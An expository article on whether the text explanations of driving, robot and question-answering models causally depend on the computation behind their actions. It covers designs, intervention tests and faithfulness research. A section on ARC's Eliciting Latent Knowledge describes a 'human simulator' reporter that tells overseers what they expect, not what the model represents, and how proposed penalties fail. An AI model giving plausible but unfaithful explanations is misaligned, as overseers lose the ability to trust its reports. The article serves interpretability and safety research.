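# How a Model's Explanations Are Coupled to Its Actions: Shared, Sequential and Parallel Output Designs

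## What would it mean for an explanation to depend on the computation that chose the action?

Some neural networks take one input and produce both an action and text that gives a reason for it. A driving model turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds and a sentence about the traffic. Robot models pair arm movements with a plan in words. Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to operate software, pair a command or a search with a paragraph of reasoning. Developers often present the text as an explanation of the system's actions. Whether it can be used as one depends on how the network connects the two outputs, because a network can generate a sensible sentence and a sensible action without either affecting the other.

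A car brakes at a crossing while its screen shows the sentence "a pedestrian is crossing". Anyone on the pavement can check the sentence against the street, but it is harder to check it against the car's decision. The network may have braked because of the pedestrian, because the car ahead braked, or because nearly every car in its training data slowed down at painted stripes. The sentence would be true of the street in all three cases. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe a sentence of this kind, ending in "so I will slow down", as a double promise: the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre, and the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Both are claims about cause and effect, so testing them requires an intervention, in which an experimenter changes one thing,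 holds the rest fixed, and observes what changes as a result.

### The parts of the network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers, the network's internal states at that depth. When a network has several outputs, they often share most of its layers. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the usual template as a shared trunk followed by a separate output branch for each task. The trunk is the part whose internal states feed more than one output. Each branch has a head, which turns those states into one kind of output, such as words or a steering path. Engineers often call the head a decoder when it has to build up a long output. *ATE-SG* (2023) defines such networks as ones in which each branch takes the output of the trunk's last layer and decodes it independently of the other branches.

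Many recent driving and robot models start from a language model that also accepts images. Further training on recorded driving or robot movements turns it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and text and outputs actions, often with text as well. The language model inside the VLA, called the backbone, processes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, patches of an image) and generates text one token at a time. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. For each position, the network computes a weight for every other position, then adds up their states in proportion to those weights. An attention mask determines which positions may draw on which. It adds minus infinity to the score used to compute a forbidden pair's weight, which makes that weight exactly zero. A designer can therefore prevent the action from drawing on the words by changing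 only the mask.

Generating movements token by token is slow. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one robot model that does this needs about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. Many designs therefore add an action expert, a separate and usually smaller decoder that produces continuous actions while attending to the backbone's states. With an action expert, the robot model π0 makes ten control decisions a second, compared with 1.3 for token-by-token models.

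### Four designs as causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. This one needs only four nodes, for the image, the internal states, the words and the action. Every design has an arrow from the image to the internal states, but the designs differ in how arrows connect the internal states, the words and the action.

In the graph of a shared-trunk design, one arrow runs from the states to the words and another from the states to the action, but no arrow connects the words and the action. Parallel decoders, which run side by side on one backbone, have the same graph. The driving model OmniDrive fits this graph on the action side, because its planning head does not take the reasoning text as input. Manalu and colleagues left it out of their experiments because editing its text could not have changed the planned path.

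An explain-first design generates the words and then computes the action with access to them, which adds an arrow from words to action. The action decoder normally also has access to the image or the internal states. This second route is a bypass path, since the decoder can use it to choose an action without relying on the words, and it causes many of the problems discussed later.

An act-first design instead produces the action first, then gives the text generator the action, the states behind it, or both. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built a driving model this way in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their text generator received the acceleration and change of course that the controller predicted, and in one version also the same weighted image regions that the controller used.

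In a strict chain, the image affects the states, the states affect the words, and the image and states affect the action only through the words.

The table lists what each intervention can change. "Can" is the right word, since an arrow permits an effect without guaranteeing a large one.

| Intervention | Shared trunk | Explain first | Act first | Strict chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the image | Words and action | Words and action | Words and action | Words, and through them the action |
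| Edit the shared internal states | Words and action | Words and action | Words and action | Words, and through them the action |
| Overwrite the words | No effect on the action | Action | No effect on the action | Action |
| Force a different action | No effect on the words | No effect on the words | Words | No effect on the words |
| Edit the image but hold the words fixed | Action | Action | Action | No effect on the action |

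Only the bottom row separates an explain-first design from a strict chain. If the experimenter erases the pedestrian from the image but keeps the sentence about the pedestrian, and the car no longer brakes, then the action did not depend on the sentence alone.

Editing internal states is harder than editing text because the experimenter has to find states that correspond to something identifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) edits the internal states of two VLAs, OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a physical robot arm. The edits changed the robots' behaviour while they ran, without retraining. In a model that also generates text, the same kind of edit can show whether a change inside the trunk changes the words and the action together.

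Diagrams of this kind predate VLAs. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sorts text models that answer questions and explain their answers into four graphs, based on whether the model generates its explanation from the question alone ("reasoning") or from the question and the answer ("rationalizing"), and whether the explanation is an input to the answer or only an extra training target. A model that reasons and then uses its explanation as an input is an explain-first design. A model that rationalizes, with the explanation only as a training target, is an act-first design. The design closest to a shared trunk generates the answer and the explanation separately, each from the question. It puts a different task word before the input for each output, so the two outputs share all their weights but come from different internal states, whereas a shared trunk gives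 both outputs the same states.

### The graph on paper and the graph in use

A network's architecture determines which parts of its computation can influence others, but not which ones do in a given case. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* about language models that generate reasoning steps and then an answer. Each token can depend on everything to its left, so the answer has access to both the instruction and the reasoning steps. In practice, the model may behave as if the answer did not depend on one of them.

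Bao and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning by corrupting the reasoning steps, for example by swapping in random digits. To test whether it depended directly on the instruction, they kept the reasoning steps and added a hint for a wrong answer to the instruction. On school mathematics word problems, corrupted reasoning cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading hint made no difference. When the model added long numbers, corrupted reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, but the hint lowered it to 22.8%. The same network, with the same weights, thus behaved like a chain on word problems and like a shared trunk on addition. Bao and colleagues call the addition pattern a common cause, and interpret it to mean that the reasoning steps explain an answer the model has already reached in another way.

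Two features of the method limit what we can conclude from a "chain" classification. The model always sees the question, so the test can rule out a separate effect of hints and phrasing on the answer, but not every direct effect of the question. The classification also relies on a significance test, which treats effects too small to detect as absent.

Training can shift a model from one graph to another. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on newer reasoning models. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers came closer to a chain than ordinary language models did, but models trained to imitate the output of larger ones showed no such gain. With random reasoning steps, GPT-4 stayed at 99.4% accuracy on addition, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the reinforcement-learning models, fell from 99.6% to 27.8%.

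Driving models can also have a connection from explanation to action that they barely use. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted contradictory rationales for the same scene, including emergency braking, a turn and hard acceleration. The models produced nearly identical paths whenever they had camera images or a record of the car's own recent motion. The paper concludes that these models produce their language in parallel with the path, even though the order of the outputs suggests that the path depends on the language.

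### Agreement and dependence

A model's words agree with its action when they describe the action it produced, whatever the cause of the match. The two depend on each other when changing one, or the internal states behind it, changes the other. One run is enough to check agreement, but checking dependence takes at least two, one with the change and one without.

A shared-trunk model can score well on agreement between its explanations and actions even if neither output influences the other. If the training data contain many cars that brake for pedestrians and many sentences that mention the pedestrian, one head can learn to brake and the other can separately learn to mention the pedestrian. The outputs may then disagree in unusual scenes, where shared states alone do not keep them consistent.

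For a driving path, dependence needs a measure of how far the path moved. A path is a list of waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed times. The average displacement error (ADE) between paths *a* and *b* with *T* waypoints each is

ADE(*a*, *b*) = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*a*ₜ − *b*ₜ‖,

the mean distance between matching waypoints in metres. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between the end points alone. If two paths lie 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres apart at four successive waypoints, their ADE is 2 metres and their FDE is 5. Researchers normally compare a model's path with the one a human driver took, and a low number means good driving. Manalu and colleagues use the same formula on two paths from the same model, one before an edit and one after it. A high number then means only that the edit moved the car's plan. It could have moved it for better or worse.

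A raw displacement would still mislead, because a model may react to any change of wording. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the displacement that a paraphrase causes in the same scene:

effect of an edit = ADE(edited, original) − ADE(paraphrased, original).

They also report how far each model's path moves when they blank the cameras, which gives a scale for judging other effects in that model. Half a metre is a large effect if the path moves one metre without the cameras, but a small one if it moves ten.

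Their results for two explain-first driving models show that the model whose path agreed more often with its text depended less on the text's content. AutoVLA's path went to the side named in its text in 187 of the 202 scenes where the text committed to left or right. Yet rewriting the decision in the text moved the path only 0.01 to 0.20 metres more than paraphrasing did, depending on the kind of edit, while blanking the cameras moved it 2.37 metres. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly below chance, but its path moved 0.48 to 0.64 metres when the experimenters rewrote the decision, which is 14 to 19% of its response to blank cameras. The comparison is imperfect because the agreement count covers only left and right, while the edits also reversed decisions about speed. Alpamayo-1.5 may respond to words about braking and largely ignore words about direction.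 Even so, an evaluator with only the agreement figures would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for dependence on content.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a related distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case there, because it encourages unwarranted trust.

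They also argue that people cannot score faithfulness by reading explanations. Anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, so readers can only judge whether it is plausible. Training data has the same problem. Kim and colleagues collected explanations for 6,984 driving videos by asking annotators to imagine they were driving instructors and describe what the driver did and why. The annotators were neither the driver nor the network, and Kim and colleagues concede that no human can truly record what the controller "was thinking". A text generator trained on these descriptions learns what an observer would find reasonable. It will produce what Kim and colleagues call rationalizations, which justify behaviour after the fact, unless the design ties it to the controller's internal state and so makes its explanations introspective.

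For models that explain first, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn faithfulness into a condition on interventions. Write *o* for the observation, *z* for the reasoning text and *a* for the action. An ordinary explain-first model generates the text with probability *p*(*z* | *o*) and then the action with probability *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*). The *o* in the second expression is the bypass path. Foutter and colleagues split the text into a scene description *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a short decision *z*₃, such as "turn right", and posit that a faithful model follows the strict chain

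*p*(*z*₁ | *o*) · *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) · *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) · *p*(*a* | *z*₃).

The model is faithful in this mechanistic sense if overwriting any step changes the later steps and the action accordingly, and the observation cannot affect the action by any other route. If an experimenter replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, even when the image shows a road on which the model would have gone straight. For the braking car, it matters that the parts of the text are tested separately, because the path might follow the words "slow down" closely but stay the same when the words about the pedestrian are changed. The text would then control the action without the stated reason having any effect on it.

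The definition is demanding and suits one kind of design. An act-first model always fails it, because overwriting a sentence cannot change an action already chosen. The sentence could still correctly report the states that produced the action, which would make it faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's broader sense. An act-first model should instead be tested in the other direction, by changing the states behind the action and checking whether the words change to match. Whether the words depend on the action is a separate question from whether the action depends on the words.

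Explain-first models with any bypass path also fail a strict yes-or-no test. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this, since an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and they asked for measures of degree instead. The camera-blanking scale is one such measure, but none is definitive. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

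### Influence during training and dependence at run time

Words can affect an action in a second way, which the four graphs leave out because it happens before the model is in use. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. Co-training uses a weighted sum of two losses. In the version of Hase and colleagues,

*L* = *α* *L*(task) + (1 − *α*) *L*(explanation),

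with *α* set to one half. Both terms adjust the shared weights. Practice at generating "a pedestrian is crossing" may therefore teach the trunk to represent pedestrians better, and the action head then works from better states. Yet neither term compares the sentence with the action. Once training ends, the weights stand still, and the only remaining question is whether the sentence of this moment affects the action of this moment.

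Lu, You and colleagues (2026), in *TacitVLA*, separate the two influences with a single change to the attention mask. They train two versions of a VLA on the same data with the same losses, and both learn to generate reasoning text. The action expert attends to that text in one version, but the mask hides it in the other, where the text can affect the action only through how training on it changed the backbone. A third version trains without reasoning text. Comparing it with the masked version isolates the benefit of training on the text, and comparing the masked version with the unmasked one isolates the benefit of having the text as an input. Lu and colleagues add that the model generates the run-time text from the same observation the action expert already has, so attending to it gives the expert more computation but no new information.

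Training a model to reason in words can improve its actions even if it writes no reasoning at run time. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained robot models first to generate reasoning and then to generate actions, and ran them without any reasoning text. These models outperformed versions that had never learned to reason in words, though their actions could not depend on a written explanation because there was none at run time. Foutter and colleagues would call the reasoning "functional", because it improves the action, and reserve "faithful" for reasoning that reflects how the model selected the action.

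Driess and colleagues use the opposite combination. Their action expert attends to the backbone's states at run time, so its movements depend on those states at every step. But a stop-gradient blocks the expert's training signal from reaching the backbone, which learns instead from text and a tokenized version of the actions.

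## Why can two outputs trained on one shared network still come apart?

Co-training minimizes a weighted sum of an action loss and an explanation loss. Let *a* and *e* be the action and the words that a network produces, and *A* and *E* the recorded action and the written explanation in its training data. The sum is then

*L* = ℓ(*a*, *A*) + *λ* ℓ(*e*, *E*),

where *λ* sets how heavily errors in the words count.

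No term in the loss contains both the action *a* and the explanation *e*. Training therefore doesn't reward the network for deriving its explanation from the states that drive its action, or penalize it for using other states, as long as the explanation matches its label. Both terms adjust the shared trunk, but each term's correction depends only on its own head and errors.

### A trunk with two units

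Suppose a trunk has just two units. The first is 1 when the car is already slowing, the second is 1 when a pedestrian is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. In the training data, these two conditions always occur together. The action head uses only the first unit, and the explanation head uses only the second.

| Situation | Already slowing | Pedestrian visible | Action | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
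| Training: pedestrian crossing | 1 | 1 | Brake | "A pedestrian is crossing" |
| Training: clear road | 0 | 0 | Keep going | "The road is clear" |
| Test: pedestrian erased from the image | 1 | 0 | Brake | "The road is clear" |
| Test: pedestrian appears while the car is at speed | 0 | 1 | Keep going | "A pedestrian is crossing" |

Both losses are zero on the training data, so training has nothing left to correct. When an experimenter erases the pedestrian, the words change but the action does not. The last row is the dangerous case because the car keeps driving towards a pedestrian described on its own screen. An evaluator who tested this network only on scenes like those in training would find that its words and actions always agree.

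Training can produce this arrangement, because the starting weights determine which units each head uses. The action head's output is *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*v*, where *s* is the slowing unit and *v* the pedestrian unit. Because *s* and *v* are equal in every training example, the error depends only on the sum *w*₁ + *w*₂. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays constant. A head that starts with both weights at zero ends at one half each and uses both units. One that starts with *w*₁ larger than *w*₂ by 1 ends at (1, 0) and ignores the pedestrian unit. The same holds for the explanation head.

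Real features are never perfectly correlated, and each head relies on whichever features best predict its own labels. This probably makes the outputs diverge more in driving, because a car's recent speed predicts its speed in the next second very well, while annotators' sentences mostly mention things they can see. The two losses would pull the heads towards different features even from identical starting points.

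The example illustrates a general result that Wu, Zhang and Ré prove in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020). They study linear networks in which several tasks share one module and each task has its own output module. If the shared module has at least as many units as there are tasks, some optimal setting of the weights gives every task exactly the solution it would have if trained alone. They extend the result to networks with a simple nonlinearity. The proof shows only that such a setting exists, and it assumes that each output is a single number. Two shared units are enough for two such outputs, and modern shared modules have thousands. Large language models also have room for this separation, as Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith note in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020).

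Researchers who build multi-task vision systems encountered this problem early. *TriangleNet* (2022), a paper on labelling the regions of an image, cites several studies that found shared representations do not automatically make a network's outputs consistent, despite speculation that they would.

*Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (Maharana, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) measured such contradictions in models that caption images, answer questions about them, locate objects and generate pictures. The researchers took the correct outputs for two tasks on the same image and changed one object in both, for example from a keyboard to a laptop. A model counted as consistent if it gave the higher probability to the correct version in both tasks, or to the altered version in both. One model, Unified-IO, preferred a caption in which a cat eats a rabbit,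 then answered "bird" when asked what the cat was eating. Contradictions were more common when the two outputs were of different kinds, such as text and bounding boxes. Larger models were more consistent because they were more accurate at each task. These models receive a different prompt for each task, so their internal states also differ. The experiment therefore shows that shared weights don't guarantee agreement, but it is weaker evidence about two heads that receive identical states.

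An obvious fix is to add the missing loss term, one that rewards agreement between the outputs. *Cross-Task Consistency Learning Framework for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) trains extra networks that predict each task's output from the other's, and adds a loss for the gap between the predicted and actual outputs. Maharana and colleagues used a loss that rewards a model for ranking the altered versions in the same order in both tasks, and consistency improved while accuracy did not fall. But in the two-unit network, the words and the action already agree on every training example, so a consistency term computed on those examples would also be zero. It would help only if it were also computed on scenes with slowing but no pedestrians, or pedestrians but no slowing.

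### Two draws from the same probabilities

Outputs can also contradict each other when both heads use exactly the same states. Imagine a fallen branch in the middle of a wide road. Drivers in the training data pass it on the left with probability *p* and on the right otherwise, and the written explanations always name the side the driver took. Both heads learn *p* correctly. At run time, each head then samples, which means that it picks an option at random according to its probabilities. The words name the left while the car goes right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse has the same probability, so the outputs disagree with probability

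2*p*(1 − *p*).

The two heads disagree 50% of the time at *p* = 0.5 and 18% of the time at *p* = 0.9. More data would not reduce this disagreement, because neither head has made an error.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves a general lower bound on the combined loss of separate heads that predict several labels from shared states. The loss is at least the joint uncertainty of the labels plus a residual, which measures how strongly the labels still depend on each other once the states are known. At *p* = 0.5, the side of the road is a coin toss, with one bit of uncertainty. The action and the words always match in the data, so their joint uncertainty is also one bit. Separate heads have a combined loss of two bits because each has to guess the same coin toss by itself, and the extra bit is Khan's residual.

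Conditioning one output on the other's sample removes the disagreement. In an explain-first design, the network samples the words and then samples the action with access to them. Every training sentence that names the left comes with a path to the left, so the action head learns to go left whenever the words name the left. This removes the extra bit of loss. Sampling the action before the words works equally well. The second head must receive the sample itself, since both heads already had the probabilities.

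Avoiding randomness is a less reliable fix. If each head always picks its more probable option, the heads agree when *p* is well away from one half, but they disagree every time if one estimates 0.51 for the left and the other 0.49. A head trained on squared error instead outputs the average of the left and right paths, which at *p* = 0.5 leads straight into the branch.

At the branch, training rewards the action head for depending on the words, because they show which side the sampler picked and the states do not. This is an exception to Lu and colleagues' point that run-time words carry no new information. In the pedestrian scenes, the states already determine both labels, Khan's residual is zero, and an action head with access to the words can reach zero loss without using them. Access to the words therefore removes the random disagreements but does not solve the two-unit problem.

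### Labels written by observers

The explanation loss also depends on who wrote the explanations, usually people who watched the scene, like Kim and colleagues' annotators. What they write depends on the video and on the annotator, not on the network's weights. If an engineer replaced the action head with one that brakes for different reasons, every label would stay the same. A perfectly trained explanation head therefore generates what an annotator would probably write about the scene.

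In the two-unit network, this label describes the street correctly but gives the wrong reason for the network's braking. The network brakes because the car was already slowing. An explanation head that gave this reason would incur a loss on every pedestrian scene, and training would correct it until it mentioned the pedestrian instead. The objective therefore penalizes a true account of the action head whenever the annotator guessed a different reason.

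The observer's sentence may still be right about the network. Annotators know why people brake, and a network that learned to drive from people may brake for the same reasons. But the sentence would then be correct because two learning processes happened to reach the same result, and it would stay the same if something else caused the action head to brake.

### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), develops the problem of human-written targets into a general argument. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a video of the room and a planned sequence of actions, works out what will happen, and predicts what the camera will show. The report then adds a second head, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation of what is happening and answers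 questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the training answers, using only cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would fit these answers. A direct translator finds the predictor's internal representation of where the diamond is and puts it into words. A human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there. The training cases contain no such theft, so both reporters give the same answers on them and have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, the simulator would have the lower loss, because it would reproduce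 the mistakes.

Sharing a trunk may even favour the simulator, because a good predictor may already contain a model of how people behave, and a reporter on the same trunk could reuse it. Christiano and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix but set it aside, since they think a reporter that models people on its own is the harder case. The possibility deserves more weight for a driving or robot model whose backbone began as a language model, because that backbone was trained extensively to predict what people write.

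Some remedies try to improve the labels used in training. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label the result using their inside knowledge. A simulator of an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. A simulator of an observer who checks for every trick a human could think of would get them right, but would still miss tricks that no human could think of. AI assistants could also help people understand and label harder cases. But training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any process that also explains it to people, and the predictor would then still have knowledge that its labellers lack.

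In the other group of proposals, both reporters still fit the answers, but an added penalty should be larger for the simulator. For each proposal, Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which it fails.

| What the penalty targets | Why it might favour the translator | Case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs only the meaning of each human concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex than human reasoning |
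| Computation time | The translator reuses the predictor's conclusions, while the simulator has to draw its own | Human reasoning about the training questions may be cheap to imitate |
| Use of the predictor's final results | The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear what happens |
| Compatibility with many predictors | The simulator uses only the video and actions, so it works with almost any predictor | A simulator can check for one particular predictor and output nonsense for all others |
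| Inconsistent answers across situations | The simulator reports tampering only where people could notice it | A reporter can produce whatever answers pass the human checks |

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on proposed solutions, describes a flawed proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal states. A simulator can satisfy it by using those states as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations compatible with the video. Its answers then depend on the internal states without reporting what they represent, so this dependence is not sufficient for a faithful explanation either.

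Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case, however rare, in which it fails, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people. They do not estimate how often ordinary training produces a simulator. They write that the objection to penalizing computation time "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, since a clever choice of training questions might overcome it. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

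Even a perfect direct translator would not be enough to explain actions. The explanation head in the two-unit network is a direct translator. It reads the pedestrian unit and correctly reports that a pedestrian is there, but the car brakes for another reason. ARC's problem is to get a network to report what it represents about the world, and solving it would not show which of those representations the action depends on.

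### When sharing does tie the outputs together

The two-unit failure cannot occur if the trunk has only one unit. That unit holds one mixture of the two features, *h* = *βs* + *γv*, and each head multiplies *h* by its own weight. Erasing the pedestrian changes *h* by *γ*, so it shifts both outputs in a fixed proportion, or neither if *γ* is zero.

Khan states the general limit in terms of information. If the trunk can hold at most *C* bits about the input, then

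information about action + information about words ≤ *C* + redundancy of the labels,

where redundancy is the number of bits the two labels have in common. "Brake or not" and "pedestrian or not" are one bit each if both answers are equally common. When they always coincide, their redundancy is one bit, and a one-bit trunk can serve both heads with the same bit. If they were independent, the trunk would need two bits, and with less than that at least one output would suffer.

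Designers can narrow the shared module only so far, because a path and a sentence need much more than one number. Some narrowing can improve accuracy, though. Wu and colleagues trained one network on six text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, and varied the width of the shared module. The network did best with 100 shared units, averaging 85.1% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for six separately tuned networks with 1,205 units in total. But accuracy on sorting questions by type fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. They didn't measure how much the outputs depended on each other, and 100 units still leaves plenty of room for separate solutions to the six tasks.

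Even with a narrow trunk, overwriting the words has no effect on the action, as in any shared-trunk design.

Even with a wide trunk, the explanation can match the action if the explanation labels come from the network's own computation. Suppose that for each training scene, a program erases the pedestrian, recomputes the action, and writes "because of the pedestrian" only if the braking stops. In the two-unit network, the braking doesn't stop, so training would penalize the pedestrian sentence but not a sentence about the car already slowing. If engineers retrained the action head to respond to pedestrians, the labels would change too.

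Using the value of an internal state as the label would not be enough to ensure that the explanation head reads that state. If the label is the value of the slowing unit, and this always equals the value of the pedestrian unit in training, the head can read either unit and still have zero loss. The training data have to include scenes, or deliberate edits, that make the two values differ.

### Shared neurons and separate subspaces

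A trunk with room to represent its tasks separately might still not do so, so researchers have to measure how much trained networks share between tasks. The amount seems to depend on how related the tasks are. Scholte and Bohte (2017), in *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions and multi-task deep neural networks*, trained one network on two related tasks and another on two unrelated tasks, using the same images, and measured how much each unit contributed to each task. Sharing was high in every layer for the related tasks but declined towards the later layers for the unrelated ones.

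Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, found a similar gradient in small networks that learned five arithmetic rules at once. When they disabled weights one at a time, weights in early layers tended to matter for several rules, and weights in deeper layers for fewer. Much of this split came from a sparsity penalty, an extra loss that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The deepest block of weights scored 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, where a higher score means the weights are more specialized in one rule. Heads usually attach at the deep end of the trunk, where these results suggest sharing is least certain.

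The type of network also affects how separate two operations are. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction in the input, and then searched for the subset of weights that each operation needs. A feedforward network cut down to its addition weights tended to add even when the instruction was to multiply. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several time steps, tended to produce invalid answers when cut down in the same way, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

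Counting shared neurons can mislead, though, because two heads can use all the same neurons and still depend on different features. Suppose the first unit in the two-unit trunk holds *s* + *v* and the second holds *s* − *v*. The action head can add the two units and halve the result to get *s*, and the explanation head can subtract the second from the first and halve the result to get *v*. One output can then change without the other, exactly as before. The two features lie in separate subspaces, that is, along separate directions in the space of the units' joint activity. A researcher who inspected the units one by one would see each respond to both features and conclude that the network mixes slowing and pedestrians thoroughly.

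Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this arrangement in recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one part of the network impairs one task but not a second, and removing another part does the reverse. The two tasks they compared were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with a smooth, saturating response function, removing neurons produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00). Removing subspaces gave a score of 0.37 when the subspaces had to be at right angles, and 0.47 when they did not. They also report that grammar and meaning occupy separable subspaces in pretrained language models, despite using the same units. This is weaker evidence about cause,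 because they tested which sentences lay close together in each subspace instead of removing the subspaces.

Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no computation in common. An action and a description of the scene that prompted it are more closely related, so they should share more of the trunk, at least in its early layers. Finding that both activate the same neurons would not show this, because the active neurons also overlap completely in the sum-and-difference trunk. A direct test would be to remove the subspace that the action head uses and check whether the description changes.

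## Does joint training tie explanations to answers in language models?

Question-answering models are easier to test than self-driving cars because their action is a single word or short phrase. Researchers call models that also explain their answers self-rationalizing. In 2020, Wiegreffe and colleagues published the first direct test of whether joint training ties these explanations to the answers. Their model was very small by current standards, so its scores are outdated, but the doubts about what such tests can establish apply to models of any size.

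### Breaking both outputs at once

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters (adjustable weights), on two collections of questions with explanations written by people. In *e-SNLI* by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), each question is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. CoS-E has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One is about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The model writes its answer, then a marker, then a sentence of explanation.

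One of the two tests, robustness equivalence, checks whether the answer and the explanation break at the same point. T5 represents each input token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added random noise with a mean of zero to every embedding, raised its variance in steps from 0 to 35, and counted how many answers changed at each step. To score the explanations, they trained two more models, one that answers from the question alone and one that also sees an explanation:

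explanation quality = accuracy(question and explanation) − accuracy(question alone).

If one output failed while the other stayed stable, the mechanisms producing them could not be closely linked. On CoS-E, both outputs were stable up to a variance of about 15, and both had failed by 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at 15, but at 20 it wrote fragments of the question. On e-SNLI, most of the change came between 15 and 30.

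The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the same input tokens matter to both the answer and the explanation. The researchers calculated how strongly a tiny change in each token's embedding would affect the model's score for its answer. They hid the 10, 20 or 30% of tokens with the largest effects, trained a new model on the resulting text, and measured the quality of its explanations. Then they did the reverse, hiding the tokens that mattered most to the explanation and measuring the accuracy of the answers. In both cases, performance fell more than when they hid the same number of random tokens.

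Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the model's answers and explanations are strongly associated, but they describe their tests as necessary, not sufficient, for faithfulness. Two networks that share no weights, one trained only to answer and the other only to explain, would probably pass both tests, although neither output could affect the other. If both received the same question with noise at a variance of 20, neither could make sense of it, so both would fail together. Hiding the word "hamburger" would make both perform worse, because both tasks need it. Wiegreffe and colleagues had trained an answer-only and an explanation-only network for other comparisons, but they ran the two tests only on the joint model.

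Adding noise is an especially imprecise intervention. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) compared it with a more precise edit on a task that asks whether a statement defies common sense. When they replaced the illogical statement with a logical one, a small Gemma-2 model switched its answer. When they added noise instead, the model gave both answers similar probabilities, because the noise had damaged its grasp of the task rather than removing a particular reason.

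The scoring also makes the two curves more similar. Under heavy noise, the model stops writing the marker between answer and explanation. The researchers count these answers as wrong, so accuracy falls to zero instead of to chance. Their quality score uses the correct answer rather than the model's, so an explanation that supports a wrong answer lowers the score even if it reports the model's reasons perfectly.

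There is also evidence that answers can rest on cues that explanations cannot use. Camburu and colleagues hid the first sentence of each e-SNLI pair from a network trained only to answer, and it still got 66% of the answers right. Certain words in the second sentence give the answer away. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" tend to appear in contradictions. A network trained to write explanations from the second sentence alone got only about 7% of them right. A joint model could therefore pick its answer from these words and build its explanation from the rest of the input, much like the trunk with two units.

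### The printed answer

T5 writes its answer before its explanation, so the explanation may depend on the answer through the answer's text, as in any act-first design. That would not require joint training, because a separate network given the question and the answer could also write a matching explanation.

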